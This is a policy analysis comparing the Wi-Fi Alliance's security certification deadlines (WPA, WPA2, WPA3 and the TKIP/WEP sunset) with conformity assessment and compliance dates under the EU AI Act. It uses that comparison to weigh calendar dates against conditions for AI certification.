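# Mandatory Wi-Fi security certification as a precedent for AI safety certification deadlines

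## How Wi-Fi certification and AI conformity assessment work

Wi-Fi certification is a private testing scheme for wireless equipment, run by an industry association called the Wi-Fi Alliance. The Alliance owns the certification mark Wi-Fi CERTIFIED, a trademark that its members may print on routers, phones, laptops and other devices that have passed its tests.

The scheme is relevant to AI policy because the Alliance had to pick a date each time it raised the security requirement behind its mark, in 2003, 2006 and 2020. Legislators now have to do the same for AI. The EU's AI Act sets dates by which companies must show that certain AI systems meet legal requirements, and several US proposals of 2026 would set more. From such a mandatory date onward, a new product must meet the requirement to obtain certification or lawfully go on sale. How hard a date is to meet depends a good deal on what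 a company must do to complete the procedure, and the Wi-Fi and AI procedures differ more than the shared word "certification" suggests.

### Who does what in Wi-Fi

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes the 802.11 standards, which define how wireless devices share radio channels, format data and encrypt it. The standards are long and have many options, so two manufacturers can both follow them and still build devices that fail to connect. A group of companies formed the Wi-Fi Alliance in 1999 to certify that 802.11 products from different makers work together (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2004).

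The Wi-Fi Alliance chooses which parts of the IEEE 802.11 standard a certified product must support. Its *WPA3 Specification* (2024), for instance, covers only a subset of functions and refers to the IEEE standard for the rest, but the Alliance's text prevails where the two conflict. The Alliance also writes the test plans. Authorised independent laboratories, whose staff the Alliance trains, run the tests, and the Alliance reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product.

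The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) describes how a company certifies a product, such as a new home router. The company first joins the Alliance by signing a membership agreement and an intellectual property policy and paying an annual fee. It then applies online and receives an identification number, which the router keeps through any later certifications. The company chooses a laboratory, agrees a price with it directly, books a date and ships two samples with the software, documentation and passwords. The company's engineers may attend the tests, but they may not touch the product once testing has begun.

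Within one business day of finishing, the laboratory tells the company and the Alliance whether the router passed. An itemised report follows within five business days. If the router failed a test, the report may include the failure mode, recorded network traffic and server logs. The company can fix and resubmit a failed router as many times as necessary, paying again each time. *The Testing Before the Test*, an undated InternetNews article, cites an Alliance figure of 25 to 30% of products failing the first round, but the figure is too old to describe today's products.

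After a router passes laboratory testing, Alliance staff must confirm three things before the company gets its certificate and permission to use the logo. The company's membership must be in good standing, the product record must be in order and the test results must be valid. The Alliance also includes the router in its public list, unless the company prefers to keep it out.

The certificate lasts for the life of the equipment, but a company that falls out of good standing loses the right to use the mark. The company must also have the router retested after making a material change to its hardware or software.

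Many products are certified through a shorter process. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification* page, a company that builds on a component that has already undergone full Wi-Fi testing can use a path called QuickTrack and run the remaining tests at its own site. A derivative, such as a second laptop model with the same chipset as a certified one, needs no testing. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2026) reports more than 85,000 certifications since 2000. That figure probably includes derivatives, in which case the number of full laboratory tests is smaller.

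### Four generations of Wi-Fi security

Anyone within radio range can record Wi-Fi traffic, so privacy depends on encryption. The Wi-Fi Alliance has certified products against a series of encryption schemes, and it wanted each new one because the previous one had weaknesses.

The original scheme was WEP, short for Wired Equivalent Privacy. It used a stream cipher called RC4, which stretches a key into a long run of random-looking bits, the keystream. The sender combines keystream and message with the XOR operation (written ⊕), which flips a message bit wherever the keystream has a 1, and the receiver applies the same keystream again to flip the bits back. This is safe only if no keystream serves twice. Take two messages P₁ and P₂ encrypted with the same keystream K:

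C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two packets are encrypted with the same keystream, combining them cancels it out, and an eavesdropper who can guess one message can read the other. To vary the keystream, WEP's designers put a 24-bit number that changes from packet to packet in front of the shared key. But 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values. An access point sending full-size packets at 11 megabits per second uses all of them in about five hours, and if a device picks the numbers at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 packets. From 2001, researchers published more serious attacks that recovered the key itself from recorded traffic.

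WPA, the 2003 stopgap, had to work on equipment that people already owned. Those devices had chips built for RC4 and little spare processing power, so WPA's encryption protocol, TKIP (Temporal Key Integrity Protocol), kept RC4 and changed only what a software update could change. TKIP mixes the base key, the sender's address and a 48-bit packet counter into a new key for every packet, which stops the keystream from repeating. It also adds a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. The code had to be light enough for old processors, and its designers knew an attacker could eventually forge it. As a crude defence, a device that detects two forgeries within a minute stops TKIP traffic for the next minute. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Security* page now describes WPA as "an interim solution" and says that TKIP has some vulnerability to cryptographic attack.

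WPA2 replaced the earlier cipher with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it uses both to encrypt each packet and to compute a tag proving that nobody has altered it. Many WEP-era chips could not run AES, so their owners needed new hardware to use WPA2. The IEEE ratified the underlying amendment, 802.11i, in the summer of 2004, and on 1 September the Wi-Fi Alliance announced the first certified products, from six companies including Intel, Cisco and Broadcom. In the same announcement, it assured buyers that WPA products remained "technically sound and secure" and that organisations could migrate at their own pace. Starting in March 2006, the Alliance required new products to support WPA2.

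The home version of WPA2 still had a weak point, the password. When a phone joins the network, the phone and router exchange four messages to prove that both know the password. Someone who records those messages can test millions of candidate passwords against them on a fast computer, without contacting the network again. This attack can find a password made from a pet's name and a birth year, but not a long random one.

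WPA3, introduced in 2018, changes that exchange by using a method called Simultaneous Authentication of Equals. Each device converts the password into a mathematical object, such as a point on an elliptic curve, combines it with fresh random secrets and sends the other device a value that hides both. The devices arrive at the same key only if they started from the same password. An eavesdropper cannot check password guesses against a recording of the exchange, so an attacker has to try each guess in a live exchange with the network, which is slow and easy to notice. The method also provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who later learns the password cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

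The Wi-Fi Alliance has required new products to support WPA3 since July 2020, but many older devices in homes and offices support only WPA2. The Alliance therefore defines a transition mode, which lets one network accept both WPA2 and WPA3 connections. A network that offers WPA3 may not also offer the older WEP or TKIP. The Alliance also prohibits transition mode in the newer 6 GHz radio band, which older devices cannot use.

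### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a statute that has been in force since August 2024, with duties that begin in stages. Its equivalent of certification is conformity assessment, legally defined as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page). These requirements cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

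Most AI software does not go through this procedure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, with a short list of banned practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems and two lower levels. A system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because its purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

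The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the first group when it amended the Act in July. AI used solely for convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference or similar matters also does not make its AI high-risk. The AI in a Wi-Fi router would presumably be excluded on that ground.

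The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who assesses each kind of system. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the company that provides the system assesses it. Providers of biometric systems, the remaining area, may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law) or, where these exist, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and under the 2026 amendments the presence of high-risk AI does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

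The Commission can move the seven self-assessed areas to notified bodies without new primary legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

#### A recruitment tool, step by step

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs must first classify the product. There is little doubt that it counts as high-risk AI, since the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example and the Commission's *Employment* page adds automated job matching and ranking.

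Article 6(3) exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. In a worked example from the European Commission, a system that recommends candidates does not qualify, because its recommendations directly affect which people employers see. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of draft Commission guidelines, reports that human involvement, such as a recruiter's, does not by itself change the classification.

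To prepare, the company needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its software, scaled to the company's size. It also needs technical documentation showing how the tool meets each requirement. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow small and mid-sized firms to file this documentation on a simplified form.

The assessment itself is then short. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the legal text, which asks for three checks:

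1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

Nobody outside the company receives a sample or has to approve the file first. The law relies on the next document, the EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, and must keep it up to date. The provider then affixes the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. A compliance guide from AgentCertified lists these steps in the same order. The company also has to enter the tool in an EU database before putting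 it on the market. All of this becomes compulsory for recruitment tools in December 2027.

The European Commission's text of Article 43 requires a new assessment if the company substantially modifies the tool. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

If the company had made a face-recognition product without applying the harmonised standards, the middle of this sequence would involve a notified body, which would examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation and could demand further tests or run its own. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the router's laboratory testing. When a system that needs outside assessment runs on a general-purpose model from the same company, the 2026 amendments generally make the EU's AI Office responsible for the assessment,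 with notified bodies doing the work on the Commission's behalf.

### Certifying a product, a process or a developer

The Wi-Fi Alliance certifies products. Its laboratories test a particular router, and the result applies to that router and its declared copies. A company with a weak engineering department can still get a certificate if its samples pass.

Other schemes certify a company's management process. An auditor examines how the company works (who signs off a release, how staff record and investigate faults) and certifies that its procedures meet a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, works this way. A company can be certified before it has built anything, and the certification does not cover any individual product it later releases.

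Certification can also apply to the developer, as a condition of doing business. In aviation, regulators approve an aircraft design and separately approve the airline that wants to fly it. Wi-Fi certification barely does this. The Wi-Fi Alliance requires a company to remain a member in good standing, but it defines membership by agreements and fees and does not examine whether the company is competent or careful.

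A declaration of conformity under the AI Act covers one AI system, much as a Wi-Fi certificate covers one product. But two of the three checks in a self-assessment concern how the provider works, and the third is a document review. A recruitment tool can therefore reach the market without anyone outside the provider having tested how it handles CVs, whereas Wi-Fi certification requires testing the router itself.

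The choice of what to certify also affects how a deadline works. A rule about products applies when a new product appears, so it needs a definition of "new". This is fairly easy for the Alliance, because a router is a physical model with an identification number and most changes to it are small. AI developers may alter a model every few weeks under the same name, and whether the AI Act treats the altered model as new depends almost entirely on the meaning of "substantial modification". A rule about processes or developers avoids this problem because it can apply to a company from a fixed date, whatever the company is releasing, but the certificate then doesn't show that a particular system passed an assessment.

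## Making a new requirement mandatory for new products

The Wi-Fi Alliance introduced WPA, WPA2 and WPA3 in much the same way. Each time, it published a test programme, let manufacturers certify products against it voluntarily and announced that the new security would become compulsory. From the mandatory date, it refused to certify new products that lacked the new security. The voluntary period grew from about 5 months for WPA to 24 months for WPA3.

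| Programme | First certifications | Mandatory from | Voluntary period | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA | 29 April 2003 | September 2003 | about 5 months | about 10 months |
| WPA2 | 1 September 2004 | 13 March 2006 | 18 months | at least 13 months |
| WPA3, for Wi-Fi 6 products | 25 June 2018 | 16 September 2019 | almost 15 months | at least 3½ months |
| WPA3, for all other products | 25 June 2018 | 1 July 2020 | 24 months | at least 13 months |

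In this section, the notice period starts with the earliest dated announcement or press report of the requirement, though manufacturers that belong to the Wi-Fi Alliance may have known sooner. Wi-Fi 6 is the generation of faster equipment that the Alliance began certifying in 2019.

### How the Alliance set each date

The Alliance rushed WPA out before the IEEE had finished 802.11i, the full security standard. It announced WPA on 31 October 2002, according to Gartner, a research firm. Dennis Eaton, the Alliance's chairman, told IT World Canada that certification would begin on 3 February 2003 and that WPA would become compulsory about six months later. The IEEE did not expect to ratify 802.11i until September 2003, so the Alliance based its tests on what Eaton called a "snapshot" of the draft.

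Testing started late, and the Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) announced the first certified products on 29 April, nearly three months behind plan. The requirement still took effect in September, only about a month behind plan, so the delay mostly shortened the period when certification was voluntary.

The Wi-Fi Alliance's announcements also differed on which products the rule would cover. In April 2003 it expected to require WPA only in "selected" PCs and PC accessories later that year. *Wi-Fi Protected Access Security Sees Strong Adoption*, its press release from February 2004, said WPA had been mandatory for every certification since September 2003. Makers of other equipment may have had much less than ten months' clear warning.

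Such a short timetable was workable because WPA ran on existing chips and few people would argue for keeping WEP.

Some products needed new hardware to support WPA2, and the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Q&A WPA2™* (2005) says that WPA2 was not created to fix any flaw in WPA. Because WPA2 cost more to adopt and was less urgent, a longer voluntary period made sense, although the Alliance did not give this as its reason.

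The plan to make WPA2 compulsory met some public opposition. In *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, Nobel (January 2005) reported that the Alliance would require WPA2 in all access points by spring 2006. Craig Mathias, an analyst at Farpoint Group, told Nobel that this was a mistake because many users would not need AES and other tools, such as a virtual private network (VPN), could often do the same job. Eugene Chang, a software executive on the Alliance's security working group, answered that even a cheap VPN server cost more than an access point, whereas WPA2 was free.

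Fourteen months later, the Wi-Fi Alliance announced that the rule had taken effect. Its press release, *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products* (2006), quoted the same analyst in favor of the rule. He now saw "overwhelming support" for the standard in the number of products that manufacturers had certified voluntarily.

The Alliance corrected its WPA2 tests while WPA2 certification was still voluntary. In the summer of 2004, a report described possible attacks on the secret that an access point shares with a company's login server. That autumn, as Nobel reported, the Alliance began requiring WPA2 access points to support 64-character secrets.

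When the Wi-Fi Alliance (2018) launched the WPA3 programme on 25 June 2018, it said that WPA3 would become mandatory as market adoption grew, but gave no date. By 28 May 2019, Bureau Veritas, which runs one of the authorised test laboratories, was telling customers to expect the requirement on 1 July 2020 (*Wi-Fi Alliance announces that WPA3 certification will become mandatory*, 2019). *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED WPA3™ Will Be Mandatory from July, 2020*, an undated notice from another laboratory company, DEKRA, repeats the Alliance's sentence about market adoption and also gives the July date.

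Thirteen months is far longer than certification takes. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Certification Overview* (2020) gives a sample timeline in which a manufacturer first contacts a laboratory on 6 January and receives its certificate on 27 February. That includes two weeks to fix faults and a second round of tests, which half of all products needed. Manufacturers therefore had most of the notice period for design work, such as choosing a chipset, writing the software and trying it out.

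### How much the Alliance made compulsory

The Alliance made the WPA3 date easier to meet by keeping the requirement small. When the programme was released, Mathy Vanhoef, a security researcher who has found several flaws in Wi-Fi security, complained that only one of the four features announced that January was mandatory (*wpa3 missed opportunity*, 2018). The Alliance had moved some of the promised improvements into separate, optional programmes, including Enhanced Open, which encrypts traffic on networks without a password.

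The Alliance later added to the requirement. *Wi-Fi® Security Roadmap and WPA3™ Updates* (Orr and Derham, 2020), a presentation by engineers from Cisco and Broadcom, lists the additions made by December 2020. One new mandatory feature was a safer way of converting the password into the mathematical object that WPA3 uses. The original method could leak information through side channels, such as the time a device takes to do the calculation. Another was a signal that makes a phone stop accepting WPA2 on a network that no longer needs it.

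Two routers can therefore both carry a WPA3 certificate but have met different requirements, depending on when the laboratory tested them. Vanhoef's criticism described the 2018 programme fairly, but starting small let the Alliance get a basic improvement into all newly tested products by a known date and add to it later.

### Which products the mandatory date did not affect

The Alliance applied the rule to new certifications, a narrower category than new products. DEKRA told its customers that a product already certified with WPA2 did not need WPA3 certification. Since a certificate lasts for the life of the equipment, a manufacturer could keep making and selling an older model under the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED mark.

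Derivatives, which reuse the wireless parts of a tested "source" product, were also exempt. According to DEKRA's notice, they could still be based on sources with WPA2 after July 2020.

Suppose a manufacturer certified a WPA2 router in June 2020. A year later it puts the same electronics into a new case and gives the model a new name. Shoppers would see a new product, but the Wi-Fi Alliance would treat it as a copy of one that had already passed. The Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Derivative Certifications Overview* (2020) lists a review time of two business days for applications to certify such copies, and a fee of $600 or $4,000, depending on the type of membership. Another company could sell the router under its own brand in the same way, provided both companies were members.

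The Alliance set no limit on the number of derivatives from one source, but each had to keep the same chipset, operating system and firmware (the software built into the device), and no change could affect the wireless functions. A company also could not base a derivative on another derivative. These rules kept the exemption from lasting indefinitely, because manufacturers eventually replace their chipsets and must then have the new design tested.

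DEKRA also said that manufacturers could still have WPA2 products recertified after a software change. This was probably sensible, because requiring WPA3 after every software change would have given some manufacturers a reason to stop fixing faults in older products.

*Off-Path TCP Hijacking in Wi-Fi Networks* (2024) tested 30 popular routers for an unrelated weakness and recorded which security each one supported. Fourteen supported WPA3, while sixteen offered nothing newer than WPA2, more than three years after the mandatory date. Some were old designs, such as Xiaomi's Mi 4C, which is two Wi-Fi generations older than Wi-Fi 6. Others may have been derivatives, or may never have been certified, since manufacturers can sell routers without certification. The sample is too small to estimate a share of the market, but it shows that WPA2-only routers were still common.

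An AI scheme would need its own definition of a derivative, because the Wi-Fi definition would be hard to apply to AI products. Two routers with the same chipset and firmware handle a wireless connection the same way, so one test can cover both, but two AI products built on the same model may behave differently if their developers gave them different instructions, tools or further training. An exemption for products "based on a certified model" could therefore exempt much of the market without good evidence that the original test result still applied.

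### Why Wi-Fi 6 products had to comply first

The Wi-Fi Alliance required WPA3 in Wi-Fi 6 products more than nine months before it required WPA3 in all other products. The requirement applied from the first day of the Wi-Fi 6 programme, 16 September 2019 (*Wi-Fi 6 certification is here, marks evolution in delivery of Wi-Fi connectivity*, 2019).

The announcement does not explain the earlier date, but the likely reason is that the programme was new. No company had a certified Wi-Fi 6 product, so there were no existing certificates to honour and no certified products on which to base derivatives. Every manufacturer already had to design around new chips and pay for laboratory tests, so adding WPA3 then cost much less than reopening a finished design. Orr and Derham described the same approach for new radio bands, where WPA3 was to be "the starting point" and devices would not support WPA2.

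Wi-Fi 6 also gave people who did not care about security a reason to buy equipment with WPA3, because it offered a faster network. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2022) reported that Wi-Fi 6 had passed 50 percent market share within three years, one year faster than the previous generation, and attributed this to demand for performance.

An AI regulator could use the same method when a new class of product appears. For example, it could require testing from the start for AI agents allowed to make payments, while giving existing chatbots more time to comply. The method works only if the class has a clear boundary, as Wi-Fi 6 does, and if developers cannot easily avoid the rule by describing a new product as an old one.

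### Did the dates drive adoption?

Manufacturers may have adopted the new security because of the Alliance's dates, or they may have been switching to it already. This matters for AI because, if the dates had little effect, the Wi-Fi case is weak evidence that a deadline can change an industry's practices.

The best evidence is the number of products certified voluntarily. For WPA, the Alliance claimed "very rapid adoption" before September 2003 but gave no figure for that period. Its count of over 175 WPA products dates from February 2004, five months after the requirement began. The accompanying product list is also misleadingly long, because more than 40 of the entries are versions of Intel's laptop cards, many made for different computer brands.

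The Alliance's overall totals allow a rough estimate. It had certified over 650 products of all kinds when WPA testing began in April. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Certifications Grow Rapidly* (2003) gives a total of over 900 at the end of September, and the total was over 1,000 by February. About 100 products were therefore certified after September, when WPA was compulsory. Subtracting these from the 175 WPA products leaves about 75 among the roughly 250 products certified between April and September, or 30%. Because the totals are rounded, the true share could be much higher or lower.

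WPA2 did better. Manufacturers certified nearly 600 products for it in the 18 months to March 2006. Over that period, the total number of certified products grew by about 1,000, from over 1,500 (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2004) to over 2,500. If all the WPA2 products were new, they made up about 60% of new certifications, but the share was lower if some were older models that manufacturers had upgraded and retested.

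DEKRA reported that more than 2,000 devices had been certified for WPA3. Its notice must date from before July 2020, because it describes WPA3 as still optional. The Alliance had completed more than 40,000 certifications of all kinds by June 2018, more than 45,000 by April 2019 and more than 50,000 by September 2019. WPA3 devices therefore made up about 40% of certifications since the launch if DEKRA was writing in April 2019, about 20% if it was writing in September 2019, and a smaller share if it was writing later.

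WPA2 best supports the view that the Alliance was confirming an existing trend. More than half of new products may have had WPA2 before it became mandatory. WPA3 also had broad industry support. Broadcom, Intel, Marvell and Qualcomm, which supply chips to many device makers, endorsed it at the launch, and Cisco promised to add it to existing access points through a firmware upgrade. Fierce Network's *Wi-Fi Alliance makes WPA3 mandatory for device certification*, a trade press report from 2020, noted that many devices already had WPA3. The Alliance is also an association of manufacturers, so it would be unlikely to choose a date that most of its members could not meet.

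But the Alliance set its deadline before WPA3 was common. In April 2019, it thanked Vanhoef and another researcher, Eyal Ronen, for reporting flaws in WPA3 "ahead of widespread industry deployment" (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2019). By the end of May, laboratories were telling customers about the July 2020 deadline.

Some of the voluntary uptake before each requirement took effect was probably also a response to the coming deadline. Manufacturers knew about the WPA requirement before testing began, and the plan to require WPA2 was public for at least 13 of the 18 months in which it was voluntary. A company designing a router in 2005 for sale in 2006 had good reason to include WPA2 whether or not its customers were asking for it, and its product would still count as early adoption.

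A better test would compare WPA3 with a similar programme that never became compulsory, such as Enhanced Open, which the Alliance also launched in 2018 and left optional for most products. Without that comparison, the most plausible conclusion is that the large chipmakers would have adopted WPA3 anyway and that the deadlines made slower manufacturers adopt it sooner. This modestly supports deadlines in AI. It suggests that a deadline can complete a change that leading companies have begun, but the Alliance never tried to impose a requirement that its leading members opposed.

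### A calendar date or a condition

A law requiring AI developers to certify their systems can set a date for the requirement to begin, or a condition such as "once the tests are proven". The Wi-Fi Alliance tried both with WPA3. It first tied the requirement to market adoption, which depended on the manufacturers the requirement would bind, so it would never have taken effect if they had held back.

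The main argument for a calendar date is that companies can plan around it. A manufacturer that knows the date can choose the right chipset a year ahead, and a laboratory can hire staff. A date also puts pressure on the people writing the tests. WPA testing began almost three months late, yet the requirement slipped by only about one month. If the Alliance had promised to act "when testing is well established", it would have had an easy excuse to wait.

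The argument for a condition is that nobody can reliably predict when a test will be ready. In 2002, the IEEE expected to ratify 802.11i by September 2003, but did so in July 2004. The Alliance planned to start certifying products for the full standard in early 2004, but started that September. It kept to its WPA timetable only because it settled for the parts of the standard that were ready. Tests can also be wrong when they first appear. The Alliance had to correct the WPA2 tests within months of launch, and outside researchers found flaws in WPA3 during its first year.

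This argument is stronger for AI than it was for Wi-Fi. A laboratory can directly check whether a router completes a password exchange as specified. It is much harder to show that a model which behaves well in a safety test will also behave well with millions of users. A fixed date could force developers to pass a test that measures the wrong thing, and buyers might then trust the certificate more than they should.

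But "once the tests are proven" is too vague to put in a law. Developers who wanted to avoid certification could dispute the tests for years, and evaluators could always ask for more research. The law would have to name the body that decides and the evidence it needs. It might require that two independent laboratories get the same result on the same system, and that the test catch systems in which evaluators had planted faults. Several developers should also have gone through the whole procedure first, to reveal any practical problems.

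The EU considered combining a condition with a date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for systems such as recruitment tools should begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027. The Act, as amended in July 2026, uses only the December 2027 date. Companies now know the start date, but the duties will begin whether or not the standards and other support are good enough.

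Because AI safety tests are still unsettled, combining a condition with a final date looks like the better design. Once the named body had approved the tests, developers would have a fixed period of notice before the requirement took effect. The final date would prevent indefinite delay. If the tests were still not good enough by then, the law could begin with a smaller duty, such as publishing the results of whatever safety tests the developer had run. The Wi-Fi Alliance made the same kind of compromise in 2003, when it certified part of an unfinished standard.

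## Withdrawing an old standard and dealing with products already in use

When the Wi-Fi Alliance made WPA2 compulsory in 2006, new products kept the older security methods. A router certified in 2008 had to support WPA2, but its owner could still set it to use WEP or TKIP. In its Q&A on WPA2, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2005) explained that the basic test for every certified product still required WEP, so that new equipment would work with old, and that the Alliance might drop the requirement over time.

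Getting rid of an old method takes a different kind of deadline, a sunset date, after which products or networks may no longer use it. In 2010, the Alliance planned a series of sunset dates, but it seems to have carried out only part of the plan.

### The 2010 schedule

The Alliance planned to remove TKIP and WEP from newly certified products in four steps, each on 1 January. It apparently did not issue a press release, and SmallNetBuilder's *WEP and WPA TKIP gone by 2014* says news this important should have had one. The article credits the journalist Glenn Fleishman with confirming the dates. *So Long Insecurity* (2010), a blog post by the wireless training company CWNP, gives the same dates as Jisc, which runs British universities' shared network.

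| From 1 January | New access points | Other new devices, such as laptops |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | TKIP-only mode barred, mixed mode still allowed | No change |
| 2012 | No change | TKIP-only mode barred |
| 2013 | WEP barred | No change |
| 2014 | Mixed mode barred | WEP barred |

A network in TKIP-only mode accepts only TKIP encryption. In mixed mode it accepts either TKIP or AES, so old and new devices can share it. Ending mixed mode in 2014 would have left AES as the only encryption a new certified access point could offer.

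Reports of the 2012 step differ. Jisc understood it to require every new device to support AES. *The Move to an ALL-AES World is Long in Coming* (2010), a blog article that quotes the Alliance's marketing director, said that new Wi-Fi adapters could not support TKIP at all. That would have stopped a new laptop from joining an old TKIP-only network. Jisc's version is more likely because it fits a plan that kept mixed mode for another two years.

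From 2011, the Alliance also let manufacturers ship certified access points with WPA2 already switched on. Until then, a certified access point had to leave the factory with encryption off, and the buyer had to set it up. The change may have protected more people than the bans did, since many buyers never change factory settings.

### Why access points went first

The Alliance did not publicly explain the order, but the way devices join a network suggests a reason. An access point broadcasts which kinds of encryption it accepts, and each laptop or phone connects using one that it also supports. The access point therefore limits which encryption every device on the network can use.

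A hotel that bought a new access point in 2011 could not run it in TKIP-only mode, but in mixed mode a guest's old laptop could still connect with TKIP while a newer one used AES. If the Alliance had removed TKIP from laptops first, a guest with a new laptop could not have connected at any hotel that still had a TKIP-only access point, and would probably have blamed the laptop. Jisc pointed out that once access points stopped offering TKIP, other devices would have no reason to support it.

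WEP was to outlast TKIP-only mode by two years, although it was by far the weaker of the two. CWNP asked why, and thought the whole schedule too slow. According to *The Move to an ALL-AES World is Long in Coming*, the Alliance kept WEP for shop payment terminals and other old hardware that owners could not upgrade. The Alliance's members had made the decision, and some of their customers still had such equipment. TKIP was easier to give up because every product certified since March 2006 could use AES instead.

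The attacks alone do not explain the dates well. Researchers published the first attacks on WEP in 2001, yet the Alliance planned to allow WEP in new access points for more than eleven years afterward, and in other new devices for about a year longer. The first serious attack on TKIP came in late 2008, when Martin Beck and Erik Tews showed that they could break it within 15 minutes. Internet News' *First WEP, Now WPA Encryption Falls* (2009) reported that by August 2009 two researchers in Japan had cut the time to about one minute. The Alliance planned to bar TKIP-only access points little more than two years after Beck and Tews's attack.

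Yet the attacks on TKIP did less damage than those on WEP, which recovered the network's key. Card industry guidance from 2009, quoted in *PCI DSS*, a forum discussion started by Hayes, explained that an attacker could decrypt certain short packets and inject a few forged ones, but could not recover the network's password. If the Alliance had set the order by the severity of the flaws, WEP would have been withdrawn first. It seems instead to have considered which owners had something else to switch to.

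Many Wi-Fi devices had yet to move off the older security protocols. Dark Reading (2010) reported that more than 60% of the Wi-Fi nodes at that year's RSA conference, an event mainly for security professionals, were still using WEP or TKIP.

### What happened to the schedule

If the Alliance had kept to its plan, no access point certified after January 2014 would have offered TKIP in any form. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi Devices* (2015), a technical note that took effect in March 2015, sets out much looser rules:

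- A certified device could not offer TKIP-only mode in its main settings, such as the web page where owners normally configure a router.
- It could still offer TKIP-only mode through a secondary interface.
- It could offer mixed mode in the main settings, although the Alliance discouraged this.

The note does not mention the 2010 schedule. It says that TKIP "no longer provides sufficient security" for homes or businesses, and that manufacturers should remove it when their own research shows that their market no longer needs it. The Alliance had replaced a calendar date with a condition, and each manufacturer could decide when that condition was met.

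There seems to be no public record of when or why the Alliance changed course. Fortinet (2016), a network equipment maker, told its customers that the Alliance had at first barred TKIP from certified products using 802.11n, then the newest kind of Wi-Fi, and "later decided to allow it" for a transition. It gave no date or reason. The 2015 note describes the secondary interface as a balance between supporting equipment already in use and reducing TKIP. The most likely explanation is that manufacturers still had customers with old devices and did not want to cut them off.

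According to the Alliance, TKIP-only mode was for products certified before 2004 and mixed mode was for products certified before 2006. The Alliance was therefore keeping a broken method available in new routers for equipment that was at least nine years old. In December 2020, Orr and Derham still listed the survival of a TKIP-only mode among the weaknesses of WPA2.

TKIP is still common in some places. For *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas*, Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef (2026) used a phone app to log nearby networks while driving through parts of the Philippines and India. TKIP was available on 513 of the 2,620 networks they detected in the Philippines (19.6%) and 851 of the 6,464 in India (13.2%). They also cite a 2019 study that found TKIP on 18% to 54% of networks in selected European countries.

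These drives covered only a few areas over a few hours, so the percentages do not describe either country as a whole. Astillo and colleagues suggest that people in rural areas replace their devices less often. That is probably part of the explanation, but few routers last twelve years, so many of these networks probably run on equipment sold after January 2014, when the original plan would have removed TKIP from new certified access points. Some of that equipment may never have been certified, but the survey data do not show which.

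The schedule did have some effect outside the Alliance. Jisc manages the British part of eduroam, a service that lets students and staff use Wi-Fi at one another's universities. It had banned WEP from the service in May 2009 but still required universities to offer WPA, even if they wanted to switch it off. In September 2010, it dropped that requirement, citing the Alliance's plan, and advised universities to check their equipment and plan replacements. A published date can be useful to network operators even if the certifier later abandons it, although they will have less reason to trust the next one.

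### WPA3 and transition mode

With WPA3, the Alliance tried to avoid a forced withdrawal. WPA3 routers must support transition mode in the 2.4 and 5 GHz radio bands, the two that older devices use. According to Orr and Derham, when an owner turns on WPA2, the router must also turn on transition mode unless the owner overrides it. A family can therefore replace its router, keep its old password and keep using a ten-year-old printer with WPA2, while its newer phones use WPA3 without anyone changing a setting.

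The drawback is that both kinds of device use the same password, which an attacker can still guess from a recording of the printer joining with WPA2. Orr and Derham point out that an attacker who finds the password can get onto the network but still cannot decrypt the newer phones' traffic.

An attacker may also be able to trick a phone that supports WPA3 into connecting with WPA2, which is called a downgrade attack. In *A machine learning approach for detecting WPA3 downgrade attacks*, Tareef, Allawi and colleagues (2025) treat this as a significant weakness of transition mode and describe software they built to detect it. The signal that the Alliance added to WPA3 in 2020 prevents the attack by telling a phone to stop accepting WPA2 on a particular network. But the network's operator has to switch it on, for example once all the network's access points support WPA3.

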